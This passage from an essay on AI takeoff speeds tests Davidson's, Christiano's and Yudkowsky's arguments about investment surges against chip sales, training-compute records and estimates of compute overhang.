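| Davidson, 2022–30 without a wake-up | 2.1× | 1.3× | 2.7× |
| Davidson, after the wake-up (share grows 2.1×) | 2.6× | 1.3× | 3.4× |
| Davidson, after the wake-up (share grows 3×) | 3.7× | 1.3× | 4.8× |
| Davidson, once the share stops rising | 1.25× | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| Actual, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.9× | 1.5× | 4.5× |
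| Actual, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 3.0× | 1.3× | 3.9× |

The leading developers were already increasing their largest runs at Davidson's wake-up pace before ChatGPT came out.

Davidson's rates imply fairly fast progress, but not an overnight jump. Including better algorithms, effective compute grows about fivefold a year after the wake-up and about 2.5-fold a year once the share stops rising. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Closing that gap through human investment alone would take about eight years. His median estimate of three years depends on AI speeding up its own development.

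Money could still cause a very fast takeoff in one of his scenarios. If the distance is a factor of 100 or less, and the largest run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips, a single company could buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and train a model 100 times as large as any before it.

### Was ChatGPT the wake-up?

Investors rushed in much earlier than Davidson's trigger, the automation of 6% of cognitive tasks, would suggest. He estimated that automating 1% of these tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to the world economy, so automating 6% would add roughly $3 trillion. In mid-2023 he put AI below 1%. Even in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of only $100 billion, though revenue understates what AI could do if every company adopted it.

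Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reports Davidson's guess that the wake-up would come around 2034, and says this already felt far too conservative. Alexander was unsure whether it had happened yet, since AI funding had not reached a wartime footing. He thought the model used a single date for convenience and that the real process was gradual. Companies' actions in 2023 support the gradual view, since Microsoft was already expanding while Meta was cutting its budget and Elon Musk had only just founded xAI.

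Davidson expected world spending on computing power to grow 1.25× a year and would have been surprised by more than about 1.5×, but spending on AI chips tripled in 2024 and grew 1.6× in 2025. Part of the difference is that Davidson had chips of every kind in mind. AI chips used a small part of the industry's advanced production lines, so their makers could expand much faster than the industry as a whole.

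Measured against new AI chips, the largest training run's share of computing power did not grow, though Davidson expected the share to double or triple every year. Nvidia sold about 32 times as much computing power in the third quarter of 2025 as in the third quarter of 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. The record for training compute rose only 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

Davidson's account of a surge after a visible result therefore fits the evidence better than his account of where the money goes. Buyers spread the new chips over many developers and uses instead of concentrating them in one run. The surge also took about two years to reach finished training runs, and Davidson says he left out lags in training and deploying AI. But the lack of faster growth in training compute is only weak evidence against a wake-up. If the leading developers had woken up by 2020, when GPT-3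 showed what larger models could do, Davidson's numbers would imply roughly the steady growth that followed.

His scenario of a single giant purchase was possible in theory in 2023, though no buyer tried anything close to it. Nvidia sold 1.1 million H100e that year. Half of them, running for 100 days at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, could have performed 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 80 times GPT-4's training compute. At $25,000 each, those chips would have cost about $14 billion, less than half of what Alphabet spent on property and equipment that year. But the buyer would also have needed a data center with around 800 megawatts of power, over five times the 150 MW that Memphis's utility expected Colossus 1 to use in 2024.

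### Christiano's case for smooth growth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects investors to act before a breakthrough rather than after it. He argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would still be enormously valuable. Somebody would therefore probably build it first and earn money from it. On his account, more people invest as they see powerful AI approaching, until no cheap opportunity is left for a latecomer to seize with a sudden burst of spending.

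In Christiano's example, a company can raise some amount of money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because the owner would have had six months of enormous profits. If this held generally, spending could at most double every six months, or grow 4× a year. Actual growth of about 3× a year is below that limit, though Christiano did not offer the limit as a forecast of training costs.

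Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to surpass humans abruptly, replied that a slightly worse AI may exist but not matter to investors, because it may not produce the exciting result that leads to a "boardroom decision to go all in". He thinks executives respond to particular results, so spending can jump even if the technology improves smoothly.

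The reaction to ChatGPT fits Yudkowsky's description of boardrooms quite well. GPT-3 had been available for more than two years, yet Google raised the alarm only after the public started using ChatGPT. Chip sales then grew about 6× in a year. Christiano's mechanism failed in the chip market because investors did not foresee this demand. If they had, they would have ordered more chips in 2021 and 2022, and Nvidia's sales would not have been flat for most of 2022.

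His conclusion held for the largest training runs, though, partly for the reason he gave. OpenAI and Microsoft had already taken the obvious next step, training the much larger GPT-4, before ChatGPT came out and other companies reacted. xAI's later runs brought the record for training compute back to the trend, but not far above it.

Smooth growth does not prove that foresight caused it. Shortages of packaging and memory, and the time needed to build data centres, would have smoothed out even a panicked rush. On Christiano's account, competition would keep the largest run near its trend even without those limits, because developers would already have taken every profitable step. But if physical delays caused most of the smoothness, a developer with plenty of idle chips could jump ahead.

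Christiano also told Yudkowsky that it is easier to make fast progress on things people have spent little money on. He put spending on AI research at perhaps $1 billion a year at one point and closer to $10 billion at another, and expected it to reach trillions by the time AI became transformative, largely in hopes of future profit. By that reasoning, 2022 was a favourable time for a jump, because the largest run cost about $40 million and several companies could have afforded one ten times as expensive. Training compute stayed near its trend even then, which supports Christiano's view, and a jump driven by new money should be harder now that the sums are so large.

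Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about what AI can do, so their disagreement cannot be settled by measuring training compute. A steady rise in computation could still produce a sudden change in ability. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny increase in the neutron multiplication factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, has a huge effect. Christiano's test for a gradual transition is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output since ChatGPT has not grown at close to either rate.

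### What new money can buy in a year

Chip sales roughly limit how much new spending can raise training compute. According to Epoch AI's figures, quarterly sales grew 6× in 2023, making them 2.4 times as high as they would have been with 2.5× growth.

Developers also train on chips from earlier quarters, so 2.4× overstates the effect. Suppose sales had always grown 2.5× a year, then grew at an annual rate of 6× for four quarters. Deliveries over that year would be 1.9 times what they would have been at the old growth rate. The total number of chips ever sold would be only 1.5 times what it would have been, because it includes chips sold before the surge.

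| Chips counted after four quarters | Computing power compared with steady 2.5× growth |
|---|---|
| Latest quarter's sales | 2.4× |
| All sales during the year | 1.9× |
| All chips sold so far | 1.5× |

Even if the full 2.4× had reached the largest training run, it would have equaled only six or seven months of growth at 5× a year, which is a very small jump by AI Impacts' measure.

Delays would make a jump in training compute harder to see. Developers install chips at different times and train models for different lengths of time, so a rise in chip sales over one year could show up in models released over two. An extra 2.4× increase spread evenly over two years would raise growth from 5× to 7.7× a year, after which growth would return to 5×. Most of the effect could go unnoticed because there are so few reliable compute estimates for record models.

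The limit on chip supply applies to the whole market, but a single buyer can get around it by taking chips that others would have bought. xAI went from nothing to 100,000 H100s at one site this way. In 2023, a buyer who wanted far more chips would have had to take them from other customers' orders, since Nvidia could not have doubled production in time. Part of the buyer's money would have paid for higher prices. Davidson acknowledges ignoring this price effect.

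A second year of 6× growth would have raised the excess from 2.4× to almost 6×, but Nvidia's sales grew less than half that fast in 2024. For new chips alone to produce a jump of ten times or more, chipmakers would have to sustain the 2023 pace for over two and a half years, which would look more like a period of fast growth than a sudden jump.

### Moving existing chips into one run

A developer can train a much larger model without new chips if it already has far more than its largest run uses. Writers on AI call this a compute overhang. Computing power builds up in research clusters and in data centres that serve customers, and a developer could redirect it to a single training run within months.

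Davidson tried to measure the overhang in 2022. Drew Lohn of the research centre CSET estimated for him that the world's discrete graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year if they ran non-stop at full speed. Davidson thought a single training run could realistically use at most a tenth of that. This was 1,000 times the training compute of Google's PaLM, then the largest publicly known model, and 100 times that of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet revealed.

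At the end of 2025, the overhang was about as large as Davidson's 2022 estimate. Roughly 12–16 million H100e of AI chips were running by then. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they could perform 4–5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, and a tenth of that is 80–100 times Grok 4's training compute. The comparison is rough because Davidson thought his estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the newer count leaves out gaming chips. Still, the supply of chips seems to have grown about as fast as the largest training runs.

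OpenAI's fleet of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 gives a concrete example. In a run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, with the chips reaching 35% of their peak speed, the fleet could perform:

1.74 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about ten times Grok 4's training compute. Epoch AI's 90% range for the fleet gives 8 to 13 times.

The table repeats the calculation for other groups of chips. A model from a training run that started in January 2026 could have been released around mid-2026, so the last two columns compare the run with the old trend at that date. Google's row uses Epoch AI's rough figure of 4 million H100e in operation.

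| Chips used for 100 days | Million H100e | FLOP (10²⁷) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple of the 4× path | Multiple of the 5× path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's fleet | 0.87 | 2.6 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| All of OpenAI's fleet | 1.74 | 5.3 | 11 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| All of Google's chips | 4.0 | 12 | 24 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| The five leading developers' fleets | 6.1 | 19 | 37 | 10 | 4.6 |

Most of a tenfold increase over Grok 4's training compute is growth that the old trend would have produced anyway in the year after Grok 4. OpenAI would have had to use every chip it had to reach 1.3 to 2.8 times the trend, a lead of two to nine months by AI Impacts' measure. A jump of several years would require computing power from more than one company.

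Several assumptions affect the result:

- **Number format.** The calculation uses the H100's 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 35% of the 8-bit peak, OpenAI's whole fleet could reach about 21 times Grok 4's compute.
- **Scattered sites.** OpenAI rents its chips from several cloud companies in many places. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, and long-distance links are much slower than the connections inside a data centre. If this cut the speed actually reached from 35% to 20% of peak, the run would be about six times as large as Grok 4's.
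- **Users.** OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve users in 2025, so a run on every chip would have meant shutting ChatGPT for more than three months.

Training at a single site could avoid most of the problem of distance. Under the same assumptions, the 1.5 million H100e at Colossus 2 could perform 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire fleet could have done a year earlier. But SpaceX has rented part of the site to Anthropic, so it would have to break or buy out the contract to use all the chips itself.

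Moving chips that a developer already owns or rents requires no new spending on hardware and no wait for deliveries or construction. The developer could finish within months, compared with the 27 months between the releases of ChatGPT and Grok 3. But at OpenAI's annualised revenue of $20 billion, closing to customers for 100 days would cost about $5.5 billion in sales, 11 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4, and many customers would not come back. Using only the research half of the fleet would protect those sales but stop nearly all experiments, including the ones developers need to prepare a run of this size.

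These costs help explain why developers didn't use the overhang for larger training runs. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though its chip fleet was growing about fourfold a year. Because companies had reasons to use their chips for other things, the years after ChatGPT are weak evidence against a sudden jump from using the overhang. We don't know what companies would do if a result convinced them that a much larger run would be worthwhile. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that training compute "could come back with a vengeance" because training runs had not kept up with the growing supply of computing power.

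### Would the next surge be different?

Another surge in spending would probably produce a smaller multiple than the one in 2023, when spending on Nvidia's AI chips grew 4.6×. Repeating that growth from 2025's worldwide AI chip spending of $196 billion would require about $900 billion a year for chips alone, more than the five hyperscalers forecast for all their capex in 2026. Epoch AI notes that yearly AI capex of $1 trillion would be almost 1% of gross world product.

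The hyperscalers also have less non-chip spending to cut than in 2022. Nvidia's compute revenue equalled only 7% of their capex that year, while worldwide spending on AI chips equalled 47% of their capex in 2025. Not all of those chips went to hyperscalers, but even if they had spent their entire 2025 capex on chips, the total would have been only about twice what was spent worldwide.

Higher prices would also absorb more of the money. The hourly cost of renting a graphics chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for capacity, according to Epoch AI. A new rush of money while memory is still scarce could raise chip prices much more than the number of chips.

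The lag could be shorter than last time. In 2023 nobody had a site for 100,000 H100s, but several companies now run sites many times that size and are building more. They have also ordered chips years ahead, so a developer that wanted more could take over an existing order instead of waiting for a new one. Installation has also become faster. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered hardware into paid use, and by late 2025 it said it could do so within weeks. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it got around 300,000 H100e without waiting for construction.

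Governments could make training compute grow even faster, though probably not by speeding up chip production. Davidson looked at munitions production in the Second World War, when states were trying as hard as they could. It grew by about 20–60% a year in most countries, and roughly doubled each year in the United States from a low starting point. AI chip production grew faster than that in 2023 without a war effort, and chips are harder to make than shells. A government would have more effect on the use of existing chips. It could approve power plants quickly, give its own projects priority for chips, or order several companies to pool their computing power. Such an order is the most plausible way to reach the last row of the table, since no developer would voluntarily give a rival that many chips.

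Davidson points out in his full report that larger training runs now would leave less room for a sudden increase later, though he adds that they could also get more investors' attention and bring powerful AI sooner. Chips added to serve customers make a larger jump possible, provided they can also train models and their owners are willing to turn customers away.
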